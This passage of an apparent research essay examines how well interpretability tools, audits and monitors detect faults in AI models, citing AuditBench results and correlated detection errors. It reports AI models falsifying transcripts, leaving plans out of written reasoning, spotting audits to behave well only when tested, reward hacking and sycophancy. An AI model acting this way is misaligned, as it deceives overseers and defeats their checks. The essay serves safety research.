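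A written description of activations adds another risk because a language model writes it, and language models can write plausible explanations of almost anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. The phrase about avoiding detection may therefore capture something important about the activations without accurately reporting a thought.

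Explanations may also leave out whatever people have no words for. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model could use distinctions that match no human concept. They point out that there are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, while an idealised space of internal states has more properties than that. The mathematics is correct but doesn't show much about real models, which store numbers with limited precision and so have a finite number of states. The paper accepts that experiments are needed to find out whether models use such distinctions. A more practical problem is that researchers mostly search for concepts they already have, such as deception or refusal, and a probe for deception will not find a dangerous tendency that nobody has named.

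Researchers also use behaviour to check interpretability methods. They accept the refusal direction because adding it makes models refuse, and AuditBench rates white-box tools by whether they lead an investigator to a known behaviour. This doesn't make the methods circular or redundant. Doctors check a new scanner on patients whose illness they have confirmed by other means, then use it on patients whose illness they can't confirm. But they have to assume it works equally well on both groups. White-box evidence therefore has its own problem of external validity, because anyone who relies on a tool to find natural faults in a large model after it has found planted faults in a small one has to make the same kind of assumption.

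### What interpretability researchers expect

Researchers in the field disagree about how much their methods can do. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which judged in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Those behaviours involve large models working for a long time in complex environments. AuditBench gives this view some support, because its white-box tools had trouble even with a fairly small model in short conversations.

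The response to the attack on Hugging Face is another reason for doubt. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own report on the attack. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and said it might have missed better attempts. By then the main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers, so nobody could question it or examine its activations. White-box evidence might have been most useful in this case but played no part, which Henry takes partly as a sign that the tools are young and partly as a missed opportunity.

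Lindsey is more hopeful about practical uses. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misconduct that a model doesn't write about and finding the causes of specific incidents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence for this optimism. On an auditing benchmark, agents with their tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the faulty model's training data.

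The two views are closer than they first appear. Neither implies that a full explanation of a current model will come soon, and a partial explanation can still be useful if it reveals one thing that isn't visible in the outputs. The hopeful view depends on developers not training models to appear harmless when inspected with the tools. If a developer penalised a model whenever its concealment features became active, the model might learn to conceal things in some other way, and the features would no longer serve as a warning.

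### Do different methods miss the same faults?

Static tests, observation in use and adversarial audits have different weaknesses, so each might find faults that the others miss. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend combining occasional deep assessments with reviews after major releases or incidents and continuous automated monitoring. They also want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold.

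How much the combination adds depends on whether the methods make independent errors. For three methods,

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first did) × P(third misses, if both did).

Suppose each of three methods finds 70% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and clean results from all three reduce a 10% risk of a fault to 0.3%. But suppose none of the methods can detect one fault in five, and each finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 70% overall, but together they miss about 20%, and the remaining risk is 2.2%. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of about seven.

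In AuditBench, investigators who could read Petri's summaries found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 for those who could only chat with the model. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, chat did better, with 60 successes to 37 for the summaries. Using both approaches would help with these two behaviours. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that all the tools had trouble with the same faults.

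Static tests and adversarial audits could miss the same fault, and one likely cause is that both contain clues that the model is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Petri's audits for reward hacking passed for real use only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor had realistic instructions, tools and code. A model that recognises audits this easily could behave well in both kinds of test because it detects that it is being tested.

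Many methods also rely on the same source, the model's own words. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, had it been running. That is a strong argument for monitoring, but if a model leaves its plans out of its written reasoning, both the monitor and an auditor who reads transcripts will miss them.

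The assessors may share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the AI models Anthropic used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using other companies' models as judges helps, as does having another developer run tests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's models, and Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Independent auditors would add more, provided they do not rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. Brundage and colleagues think it is not yet feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company.

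Researchers could measure the overlap by running every method on the same set of planted faults and counting the faults that all the methods miss. That count would be more useful than a separate detection rate for each method. In the example above, a fourth method that found 99% of ordinary faults and no difficult ones would leave the risk at 2.2%, while one that found half of the difficult faults and no ordinary ones would cut it to 1.1%.

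The best argument for continuing with white-box methods despite their modest results is that they draw on information the other methods don't use. No one has yet shown that they find the faults the others miss. On the AuditBench models trained most strongly not to confess, adding these methods to chat gave slightly worse results than chat alone.
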